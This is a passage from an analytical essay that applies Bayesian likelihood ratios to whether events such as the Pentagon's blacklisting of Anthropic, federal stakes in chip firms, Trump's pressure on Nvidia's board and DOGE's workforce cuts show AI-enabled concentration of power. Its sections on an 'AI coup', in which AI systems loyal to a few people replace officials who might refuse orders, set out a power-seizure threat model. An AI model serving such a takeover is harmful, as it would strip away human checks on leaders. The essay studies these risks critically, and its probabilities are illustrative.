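One ordinary explanation is procurement control. Buyers, especially militaries, dislike suppliers telling them how to use a product. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the Pentagon's case, arguing that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The military also had a particular reason to worry, because an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás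 Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

The Pentagon's demand has precedents. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by a dead gunman. Apple refused because it thought the software would endanger other customers. The government dropped the case six weeks later, after someone else unlocked the phone. The Obama administration did not stop federal agencies from buying Apple products. Procurement control can explain why the Pentagon wanted its clause and changed suppliers, but not why a housing agency had to stop using Claude or why defence contractors could not use it for unrelated work.

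Retaliation against critics explains the breadth of the punishment better. In 2025 Trump issued executive orders against five large law firms, several of which had employed or represented his opponents. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and required agencies to make contractors disclose any business with the firms. One of the five, Paul Weiss, made a deal with the White House, as did eight firms that had received no order. The other four sued, and federal judges ruled for all of them.

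Universities faced similar pressure. The administration cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts at Columbia, which later agreed to pay more than $200 million. In April 2025 it froze $2.2 billion in funding for Harvard within hours of the university's public refusal of its demands, and a judge later found that the freeze was unlawful retaliation. But when the administration invited nine universities to sign a "compact" in October 2025, most declined, and it did not immediately freeze their grants.

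The base rate of punishment is hard to estimate from these cases because it depends on which refusals are counted. It is 100% if only Harvard's is counted, but less than a quarter if the universities that declined the compact are included. Harvard's case is closer to Anthropic's, because both publicly rejected a direct demand after officials had threatened them. The probability that the administration would punish such a refusal by more than ending the contract might be about 0.7.

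The last explanation is personal conflict. Hegseth's announcement attacked Amodei by name and accused his company of arrogance, and Anthropic's political donations had put it at odds with the White House over AI regulation. Amodei told staff in an internal message on 27 February that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Lin found no sign that officials had seen the message before they acted, which suggests it did not provoke the designation. Personal quarrels also often go no further than threats. Trump threatened Elon Musk's government contracts in June 2025, for example, but did not follow through.

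War makes all three explanations more plausible. The dispute peaked on the eve of the war with Iran, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3. Because Truman wanted to force companies to keep supplying the government, the seizure is a closer precedent for Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act than for the blacklisting. Wartime seizures were also more common than this famous case suggests. Roosevelt had seized dozens of businesses during the Second World War, and most of those seizures are now forgotten.

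The causes could easily have worked together. Lin described negotiators making progress by email while Hegseth prepared a public punishment, which suggests that some officials wanted a contract and others wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

These cases help estimate how likely the response was under O once the Pentagon had made its demand. Anthropic had always kept its two restrictions, so a public refusal might have had a probability of 0.8. Punishment would then follow with a probability of 0.7. The government had already used the Alien Enemies Act and emergency economic powers aggressively, so the probability that it would choose a power meant for foreign threats was perhaps 0.6. Multiplying the three gives about one third, the figure used earlier.

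### Exceptional danger or contract dispute

Many who saw the episode as dangerous were worried about government power in general. The National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* accepted that the Pentagon could change suppliers but called its use of the designation as a punishment "grossly improper". Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers and 149 former judges. If they are right, the government abused its power, as the retaliation explanation says, but their objection would be just as strong if Anthropic had nothing to do with AI.

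Supporters of the Pentagon described the dispute as an ordinary disagreement with a supplier, though they also thought the stakes were high. Michael said after the September ruling that soldiers would sleep better knowing no company could insert its opinions into the chain of command. On CNBC in November, he still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said its terms ruled out weapons development. RedState's account favours the Pentagon's victory, but it reports that Anthropic had permitted weapons development and had refused to permit autonomous weapons.

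The two courts disagreed over whether the Pentagon acted because of a contract term or because of public criticism. Katsas's account supports giving more weight to procurement control, and Lin's supports giving more to retaliation. Because both are ordinary causes, neither ruling is much reason to move from O to C.

A better argument for C is that the limits Anthropic refused to drop can check leaders' power. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials who might disobey, and an AI model that declines to conduct mass surveillance is a small version of the same check. Amodei had warned in a January essay about "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Stead and Hobbs called the dispute a warning shot. On this view, the government's attempt to remove such limits from every AI system it bought matters a great deal, even if its only motive was a dislike of suppliers that impose conditions.

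This is a serious reason to worry about X, but weaker evidence for C. The clause shows only what officials wanted permission to do. If their power over Anthropic came from the federal budget and a 2018 procurement law, AI did not give them that power.

Hegseth, by contrast, accused Anthropic of wanting to "seize veto power" over military operations, which would make the company the small group with AI-derived power. Officials' continued interest in Claude and the newer Mythos model gives this some support, as does Hegseth's praise for Claude's "exquisite capabilities". But if Anthropic's AI had made it more powerful than the Pentagon, the company should have been able to keep its contract on its own terms, and it could not.

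### The precedent set by the appeals court

The September ruling could make X more likely, even if the dispute provides no evidence about C, because it allows the government to treat a supplier's safety limits as a security risk without proving bad intent. The National Law Review notes that the same reasoning could cover any software company that can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying. A National Law Review article on compliance makes a similar point about American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

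CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, also objected. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the precedent "troubling" and warns of uncertainty for contractors. An AI company that wants federal business might now hesitate to train its models to refuse lawful requests. That would matter more as AI systems took over work that soldiers and officials do now.

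Suppose that a lasting precedent of this kind makes X one percentage point more likely. An analyst who gave such a precedent a 20% chance before the dispute, and now thinks it has a 60% chance of surviving, should raise P(X) by 0.4 points (0.40 × 1), from the earlier illustrative 9.5% to 9.9%. If the full court then rejected the panel's reading for good, the estimate should fall to 9.3%, below the original 9.5%, because the original already included a 20% chance of such a precedent.

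The size of the one-point effect is a guess, and other consequences could offset it. Lin ruled that officials cannot use procurement to punish criticism, although a district court's opinion does not bind other courts. Congress could narrow the statute or limit AI surveillance. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that what Congress said about the threats it had in mind already contradicts the panel, which relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling.

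### A range for the dispute

The demand for all lawful uses has an illustrative probability of 0.7 to 0.8 under C and 0.5 to 0.7 under O, so its likelihood ratio is between 1.0 and 1.6. Someone who thinks this Pentagon would have rejected any supplier's restrictions, whatever the product, would use a ratio near the lower end.

Given the demand, the probability that Anthropic would refuse and then be designated is 0.3 to 0.4 under either hypothesis. A group of officials with AI-derived power might have punished Anthropic more readily, but it might also have needed the company's cooperation less. If the group were inside Anthropic, the government would probably have backed down. Because some of these possibilities make the outcome more likely and others make it less likely, the likelihood ratio ranges from about 0.75 to 1.3. The split between the courts adds almost no evidence, since independent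 judges could have divided this way under C or O.

Multiplying the two ranges gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.75 to 2.1 for the whole dispute. This would move a 30% prior for C to between 24% and 48%, and P(X) from 9.5% to between 8.6% and 12.2%, before adding the 0.4 percentage points for the precedent.

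## Federal stakes in chip companies and pressure on Nvidia's board

By the time the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, the federal government already owned about a tenth of Intel and had asked two other chip companies for a share of their sales to China. In November 2026, President Trump also pressed the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to take back a chief executive who had just resigned. Someone who believes C could interpret these events as a president taking control of the hardware that AI runs on. But the same administration took stakes in mining companies and acquired a veto over a steelmaker. Those deals help an analyst estimate P(E | O), because they show how the government treated important companies that have little to do with AI.

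### Intel and the export fees

In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged ties to China. Intel and the government reached a deal within weeks. Trump said he had told Intel, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company," and that Intel said yes (Fortune, 2025).

The terms of the US government's stake in Intel limited its control over the company. According to Intel, the government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised. Of this, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It can buy another 5% only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

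That same month, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he wanted 20% of the revenue from certain AI chips in return for licences to sell them to China. Huang asked for 15% and Trump agreed, according to The New York Times' *Trump Has Made Himself Commander in Chief of the Chip Industry* (2025). The administration planned to collect the same kind of fee from Nvidia's smaller competitor AMD. The newspaper found no precedent for charging companies for export licences.

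Exame's *Como Huang convenceu Trump a liberar as vendas da Nvidia* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, this time in exchange for 25% of the sales. The government may have earned very little from the deal. Lau and colleagues report that none of the chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026, and that Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China.

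### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November 2026. He had acknowledged an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denied. On 17 November the board's chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back. On 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to a regulatory filing described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

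In between, Trump had publicly urged the company to rehire Huang. After the vote, he told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*. The news site Semafor reported that Trump had dialled into a board meeting, but he said only that he had been represented at it. Huang later testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the directors (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

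The board confirmed that senior officials had given it information, and said this had convinced the directors that Huang's return posed no security risk. It did not name the officials or disclose what they had said.

It is therefore well established that Trump pressed the board, but not that his pressure was decisive. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after the resignation. More than 200,000 people had signed an open letter supporting Huang, including about 10,000 whom the organisers identified as employees, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, attributed the pressure on the directors to both the falling share price and the president. A board can also reverse itself this quickly without pressure from a president, as OpenAI's did in 2023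 when it reinstated Sam Altman within days of firing him, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

### The same methods in steel, minerals and oil

The table lists the Intel deal alongside some of the administration's deals in other industries. Most of the terms come from The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) and Barchart's *The White House is Now a Hedge Fund* (2026).

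| Company | Date | Federal stake | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | June 2025 | Golden share, apparently with no equity | Veto over plant closures and other decisions; one director |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | July 2025 | About 15% | $400 million for preferred shares, plus warrants (rights to buy shares later) |
| Intel (chips) | August 2025 | 9.9% | $8.9 billion; no board seat |
| Lithium Americas | Autumn 2025 | 5%, plus 5% of its mine venture with General Motors | Part of a revised $2.26 billion federal loan |
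| USA Rare Earth | January 2026 | 10% | Part of a package worth up to $1.6 billion |
| L3Harris's missile business | April 2026 | Less than 20% | $1 billion from the Pentagon |
| North American Blue Energy Partners (Venezuelan oil) | August 2026 | 35% of its parent company | Part of a deal that included 100-year oilfield concessions |

The government's strongest formal powers are in steel. Trump demanded a golden share before he would let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. A golden share lets its holder block certain decisions, however small the holding. Spotlight PA (2025) reports that this one covers closing or idling plants, moving jobs abroad, changing the company's name and buying American competitors. While Trump is president, these decisions require written consent from him or someone he chooses, according to S&P Global.

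The administration soon used this power. In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop production at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and said Trump would use the golden share to prevent it. The company reversed its plan within days, as Fortune reported. The president changed how a company ran its factories, and AI had no obvious part in it.

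MP Materials is the closest match to Intel. It runs the only working rare-earth mine in the United States, and Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced logic chips in the country. Each was the main domestic source of something the government feared having to buy from Asia, and the government bought stakes in both within about six weeks.

### From counts to a likelihood ratio

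No federal agency publishes an official list of the stakes (Ehsan 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had counted 43 deals by late October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Fourteen were in chips. The other 29, about two-thirds of the total, included at least 16 in metals, minerals and other natural resources and nine in quantum computing.

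These figures depend on how researchers classify the deals. The 14 chip deals include Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, two companies trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Without them, the chip industry's share falls from 33% to 28%. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts each company once and leaves out investments by the federal development bank, which Congress authorised in 2018. In September it listed 30 deals, while the Council listed 39.

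By dollar value, however, chip companies had received 52% of the federal equity investment by June, according to WTOP News' *Uncle Sam Is Buying Stocks. Should Investors Follow?* (2026), but Intel alone accounted for about four-fifths of that.

An analyst also needs to know in how many industries the government could have taken a stake but did not. As with election spending, the choice of comparison group must not depend on the outcome, so a list that existed beforehand is better. Between March and the start of July 2025, the Commerce Department opened investigations into whether imports of nine kinds of goods threatened national security: chips, critical minerals, copper, timber, medicines, trucks, aircraft, drones and polysilicon (a raw material for chips and solar panels).

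The list has eight industries besides chips. The government later took stakes in two of them, critical minerals and, through Trilogy Metals, copper. The Council's count leaves at most four deals for all other industries, so the government has probably taken stakes in between two and six of the eight.

Let r be the proportion of comparison industries in which the government took a stake. Under O, r is also a reasonable first estimate of the probability of a stake in chips. Suppose, for illustration, that C doubles the odds of a stake. The odds rise from r / (1 − r) to 2r / (1 − r), which is a probability of 2r / (1 + r). Dividing that by r gives:

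> likelihood ratio = 2 / (1 + r)

| Comparison group | r | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for C from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The non-chip companies in the table of deals | 100% | 1.0 | 30% |
| Industries under investigation, if six of eight had a stake | 75% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Industries under investigation, if two of eight had a stake | 25% | 1.6 | 41% |
| Large American companies in general (assumed rate) | 1% | 2.0 | 46% |

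The more often the government uses the same instrument elsewhere, the closer the ratio gets to 1. But an analyst can produce almost any ratio between 1 and 2 by choosing the comparison group. The table of deals includes only non-chip companies that made deals, so their rate is necessarily 100%. Using all large companies instead makes the rate too low, because the group includes companies the government had little reason to buy into, such as restaurant chains.

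Eight industries is also a very small sample. The list leaves out steel, which the Commerce Department had investigated in Trump's first term. Adding it would change two of eight to three of nine and lower the ratio from 1.6 to 1.5. Even if the right count were known to be three of eight, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 14% to 69%. The true uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats the industries as independent cases, but the same few officials negotiated many of the deals.

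The comparison industries also have some connection to AI. Data centres need copper, and some chips need rare materials, so demand for AI may have encouraged some of the mining deals. This would be a serious problem if the analyst were measuring AI's effect on industrial policy. It matters less for C, because a government that buys into a mine to compete with China over AI is still practising industrial policy. The steel and Venezuelan oil deals also have little to do with AI.

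Under O, chips were probably more likely than the average industry on the list to attract a stake. The government had already awarded Intel billions of dollars, so it could acquire shares without asking Congress for more. A probability of 0.5 to 0.8 under O seems reasonable, which gives a ratio between 1.1 and 1.3. The bottom of the ratio's range should be about 0.9, because C might be true of a group inside the industry, and executives with unusual political power would have had less reason to give the government a tenth of their company.

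The export fees are harder to match with a case outside AI. In the summer of 2025 the administration lifted recent restrictions on selling ethane, jet engines and chip-design software to China without charging a fee, though it did so as part of a trade truce. By that comparison, the fees were specific to AI chips. More broadly, though, they resemble the golden share, because in both cases a president demanded something in return for an approval. A small allowance for the fees raises the top of the range for the stakes and fees together to 1.4.

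### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

The federal government took much larger stakes in companies during the financial crisis. It bought shares in about 700 banks, took almost 80% of the insurer AIG and ended up with about 61% of General Motors. In March 2009 the Obama administration also made General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. Governments can therefore buy into companies and decide who runs them without help from AI.

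These cases are still a poor source for a base rate. The companies were close to collapse, or the government feared they soon would be, and Congress had approved money for the rescue. Most of the banks received standard terms. The government intended to sell its shares after the crisis, and it sold the last of its General Motors shares in 2013. Intel was struggling in 2025 but was not about to fail, and Nvidia was one of the most valuable companies in the world. Economic historians told The New York Times that Trump's intervention was the most aggressive since 2009 and that nothing had provoked it.

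An analyst who compared the chip deals only with the rescues would overestimate how often governments take stakes in companies in normal times. But the absence of a crisis lowers the probability of the chip deals under both C and O. It also makes Trump's mining and steel deals harder to explain. His own preferences explain all these deals better than AI does.

### How unusual the pressure on Nvidia was

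The Nvidia episode has fewer close precedents, because Trump helped restore a chief executive at a company that had not needed a rescue. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, still saw it as part of "the same playbook" as the administration's other interference in management. In August 2025 Trump had told the head of Goldman Sachs to find a new economist after the bank predicted that consumers would bear much of the cost of his tariffs.

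Trump also had ordinary reasons to help Huang. The two had met privately at least six times in 2025, and Huang had contributed to the president's new White House ballroom. Nvidia's falling share price was hurting the wider stock market soon after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. The historian Tevi Troy expected Trump to court business leaders even more under a Democratic Congress, because a president can make deals with them without Congress.

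Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research company eMarketer, was more worried and thought Huang's return raised questions about how much influence individual leaders have over the future of AI. On this view, Trump and Huang helped each other overcome a board that was supposed to restrain Huang. That is a real loss of accountability, but it favours C only if AI gave them the means. Trump had his office, his control of the security assessment and his ability to move markets, while Huang had a record of making shareholders rich, which has protected founders in many industries.

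Congress also remained willing to challenge both of them. On 3 December, Republican senators joined Democrats in attacking Huang at a public hearing, and the Republican committee chairman was willing to subpoena Nvidia's directors, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang testified he did not believe Trump expected anything in return, though he would have had reason to say this whether or not he believed it.

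After Huang resigned, the probability that Trump would press for his return was perhaps 0.3 to 0.4 under O, given how Trump had treated Intel and U.S. Steel. It might be 0.35 to 0.45 under C, because a group that depended on AI for its power would want an ally running the main chip supplier. It should not be much higher, since such a group might have worked more quietly or kept Huang from having to resign. The likelihood ratio of C to O is therefore between about 0.9 and 1.5. The board's reversal adds little evidence, because the share price put pressure on the directors under both hypotheses.

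### Whether chips matter more than steel

A critic could accept all these comparisons and still object that control of Nvidia would concentrate power more than control of U.S. Steel. A president who controlled U.S. Steel could keep a plant open in Illinois, but one who controlled Nvidia's chip supply could help decide who builds the most powerful AI systems. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for AI chips in July 2025, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*.

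The critic is right about the consequences, but they affect P(X) directly, not the likelihood ratio, as with the appeals court's precedent in the Anthropic case. If Trump's new influence over Nvidia raises the probability of X by half a percentage point under either hypothesis, P(X) rises from the earlier illustrative 9.5% to 10%. The same pressure on U.S. Steel would leave P(X) at about 9.5%.

The importance of chips makes intervention more likely under C, as the critic might reply, but also under O, because industrial policy favours whatever a government considers important.

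Half a percentage point may also be too much. The Intel shares give the government no control over who receives AI chips, and Intel makes few of the chips used to train the leading systems. Export licensing gives the president more power over chip supply than the shares do, and he had that power before these deals. His influence over Nvidia is informal and may not outlast his friendship with Huang. But a president who can help choose the chief executive may gain influence over decisions that no licence covers, such as which American companies receive scarce chips first.

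### A range for the stakes and the board

The illustrative likelihood ratio is 0.9 to 1.4 for the stakes and export fees together, and 0.9 to 1.5 for the pressure on Nvidia's board. The second range already accounts for Trump's earlier dealings with companies. Their product is roughly 0.8 to 2.1, which would move a 30% prior for C to between 25% and 47%. P(X) would move from 9.5% to between 8.8% and 12.1%, before any allowance for what influence over Nvidia might make possible.

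Someone who sees both as results of Trump's general approach to business should use a ratio near 1. Someone at the top of the range would have to think that the export fees had no real counterpart elsewhere, and that Trump would have been noticeably less likely to intervene for the head of an equally valuable company in another industry. The second claim could become easier to judge if another large company removes a chief executive whom Trump likes.

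## Job cuts and AI use in the federal government under DOGE

Trump used his power over companies in the chip deals and over the government's own staff through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in early 2025. More than a tenth of federal employees had left within a year, while DOGE promoted AI across the agencies. Of the five cases, this one looks most like a mechanism behind C, in which AI replaces officials who might refuse a leader's orders. But a smaller civil service that uses more AI could have come about in several ways. An analyst can test the mechanism by breaking it into links and looking for evidence of each.

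### Staff cuts, court orders and reversals

Trump created DOGE as a temporary organisation on his first day back in office. Within days the administration had frozen most hiring and offered civilian employees a "deferred resignation", which let them stop work and collect their salary until the end of September. The offer email said the administration could not give "full assurance" that their jobs would survive, according to KSL's *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade*. Agencies then dismissed many probationary employees, mostly recent hires with few job protections, and prepared for layoffs.

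The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that the combined staff of 22 major agencies fell 11.3% between December 2024 and January 2026, from 2.27 million to 2.01 million. About 378,000 people left and the agencies hired 127,000. Resignations and retirements made up 83% of the departures, and formal layoffs about 2%.

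Other counts cover different employees and dates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a loss of 287,000 federal jobs in 2025, the largest since 1946, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A "Balancing Act" in Which One Sector Did All the Balancing* (2026). Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) put the net loss under Trump at 278,000 by June 2026.

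Courts and Congress resisted some of the cuts. Two federal courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate fired probationary employees, but higher courts suspended the orders. In September 2025 a judge in California ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to direct those firings, and the administration appealed. That November, Congress cancelled the layoffs that agencies had begun since 1 October and banned new ones until the end of January. Some agencies rehired people they had let go, though GAO could not determine how many.

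Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025, days before he and Trump fell out in public. By November, the head of the personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised entity. A related office, the U.S. DOGE Service, continued to recruit technologists and help agencies use AI.

### The "AI coup" argument

Less than three weeks after DOGE began, the online journal Tech Policy Press published *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025), which called DOGE's work a coup. Salvaggio argued that AI could change who governed without being good at government, as long as it looked like a plausible substitute for officials for long enough to get rid of them. Whoever wrote the instructions for the chatbot that replaced them could then redirect the institution. If the system failed, the government would depend on the technologists who had built it to repair it. A day later, *It's Time to Worry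 About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) also warned that AI could replace civil servants.

Only part of Salvaggio's argument supports C. If AI was merely the excuse for removing officials, the president could have gained the same thing by complaining about waste, as politicians have done for generations. C requires AI to be more than an excuse, for example by doing the work of the people who left while under the control of far fewer people.

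Salvaggio also said the first sign of a completed coup would be an automated system taking over Congress's control of government spending. No such system is known to exist. Trump withheld $4.9 billion in foreign aid in August 2025 by sending Congress a cancellation request too late in the budget year for it to act, which required no AI.

### Testing a mechanism instead of an outcome

The replacement mechanism has four links:

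- Cuts: officials leave their posts in large numbers.
- Substitution: AI does the work they used to do.
- Control: the AI answers to a few people.
- Refusal: orders that staff would have refused now go through.

An analyst can estimate a likelihood ratio for each link, given that the links before it are in place, and multiply the ratios:

> ratio for all four links = ratio for cuts × ratio for substitution, given cuts × ratio for control, given cuts and substitution × ratio for refusal, given the other three

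Each ratio measures only what its link adds. The table gives illustrative probabilities that investigators or journalists would have documented each link by December 2026. The last column shows the probability of C, starting from a 30% prior and updating on all the links down to and including each row.

| Link documented | Probability if C | Probability if O | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for C |
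|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts of about a tenth of the workforce | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 32% |
| Substitution on a large scale | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 49% |
| Control by a few people | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Refusal overcome by AI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 | 96% |

Substitution has a probability of only 0.30 under C because C could be true through another mechanism, such as exclusive access to a powerful model. Its probability under O is 0.15 because employers automate work for ordinary reasons. The refusal link has by far the highest ratio, since ordinary politics has easier ways to deal with officials who refuse.

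Someone who sees the cuts and imagines the other three links will feel about 96% sure of C, although the evidence supports only 32%. A thorough search that found no large-scale substitution would lower the 32% to 28%, because that result has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.85. The drop is small because there would still be other routes to C.

### Cuts without AI

Earlier presidents cut the civil service or punished civil servants without using AI. Under Bill Clinton, the federal workforce shrank by more than 300,000 between 1993 and 2000. In 1994, Congress set a target of cutting about 273,000 posts and authorised payments of up to $25,000 for employees who left. Clinton's officials argued that information technology would let a smaller government work better, much as DOGE argued about AI.

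In August 1981 Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had defied his order to end an illegal strike. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff kept planes flying while the government trained replacements. This resembles the mechanism in C because a president replaced people who refused his orders, though he replaced them with other people rather than AI.

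Trump's own record is the closest precedent. He sought more control over officials in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he signed an order creating Schedule F. The order would have put officials whose work influences policy in this new category and made them much easier to fire. Joe Biden revoked it, but Trump revived it on his first day back in office. His administration estimated that it would cover about 50,000 posts.

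The 2025 cuts were faster than Clinton's and had much less support from Congress. Their speed makes them less probable under O, but also under C, unless AI made that speed possible. The administration's preferences explain the pattern of cuts better. GAO's figures show that the Department of Education, which Trump had promised to close, lost 46% of its staff. The Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, lost less than 1%.

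A probability of 0.5 to 0.55 under O accounts for both Trump's known aims and the unusual size of the cuts. Under C, 0.5 to 0.6 seems reasonable, because a group that expected AI to replace officials would be somewhat keener to remove them. The likelihood ratio for the cuts alone is therefore about 0.9 to 1.2.

### Whether AI took over the work

Officials did say they wanted technology to replace staff. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran a technology office at the General Services Administration, told his team that a shrinking government was a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would partly make up for staff losses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology.

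The main official record of federal AI use is the inventory that agencies must send to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, using a higher 2024 total.

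Neither percentage measures how much work AI took over. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses for which it had information were still in the pilot stage or earlier. Reported uses were also growing before DOGE. They nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024 at 11 agencies in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

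If AI had been replacing the people who left, the agencies that relied on it most for important decisions might have made the deepest cuts. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445 uses that agencies classed as "high-impact", but lost only 7% of its staff. The comparison is crude because the department is also one of the largest, but it doesn't support the idea that AI determined where the cuts fell.

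The best evidence about a single agency comes from the IRS, which lost so many AI specialists that the cuts probably delayed automation. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), one research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. The chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. The IRS rehired some of the people it had dismissed, but moved many of its AI staff to other work. One official said the agency might never use a model for choosing which tax returns to audit, because there might be nobody left to do the audits.

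Someone planning to run the IRS with AI would probably have kept the people who knew how to build it. Haste could explain losing them even if there was such a plan, so this is only mild evidence against C. The growing use of the agency's chatbots and voice bots is some evidence for C. Taxpayers had nearly 25 million sessions with them in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million a year earlier, though many of those people might not have reached an employee otherwise.

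Much of the departed employees' work went undone or took longer. CBPP's *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from a think tank critical of the cuts, describes slowdowns in hurricane repairs, the removal of lead from schools and answers to Social Security claimants. In December 2025 the government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said he had not yet seen the "whole cloth displacement of an individual" by AI or any other technology, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*.

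### AI agents in 2026

Finding no substitution in early 2025 would have been very weak evidence, because chatbots of that period could not have done most officials' jobs under either hypothesis. If investigators had a 5% chance of finding large-scale substitution under C and a 3% chance under O, finding none had a likelihood ratio of 0.98 (0.95 / 0.97). By late 2026, AI agents could carry out long office tasks with little supervision, so the table uses 0.30 and 0.15, and finding no large-scale substitution is now more informative.

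Federal agencies have started to use AI agents for real work. Konkel (2026) reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that nearly 200 were running autonomously at the Pentagon's supply agency by September 2026. In a survey sponsored by ServiceNow, which sells such agents, 15% of federal technology executives said they had put agents to work, and another 53% were exploring or testing them (ExecutiveGov, *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?*, 2026).

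So AI is already partly substituting for federal employees on routine tasks. No public audit has found that agents do a large share of the departed employees' work, but the inventory would be a poor place to check. It omits the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and, according to Brookings, any AI that agencies deployed through DOGE. A loyal AI workforce would matter most in these omitted areas.

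So far, AI has spread quickly, but there is no documented case of it replacing workers on a large scale. The illustrative probability of this pattern is 0.6 to 0.75 under C and 0.75 to 0.85 under O, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 to 1.0.

### Who controls the systems

DOGE's access to data alarmed people partly because a small team could use the whole government's records to build powerful AI tools. The best-documented case is at the Treasury, where GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) found that one DOGE employee had access to three payment systems in January and February 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks* reports that the Treasury mistakenly gave the employee temporary power to change and delete data in one of the systems, but that GAO found no evidence that anyone had changed data.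 MeriTalk reports that the bureau that runs the systems had applied only five of 14 security controls.

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* concluded that a DOGE team had requested access to several National Labor Relations Board systems but had not used them, though the review did not cover the period before 16 April 2025. In June 2025, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued.

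Access to data is part of controlling AI, but it is also part of ordinary audits and snooping, so evidence about the AI tools is more useful. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, uses two AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, has suggested using AI to keep agencies' work consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent".

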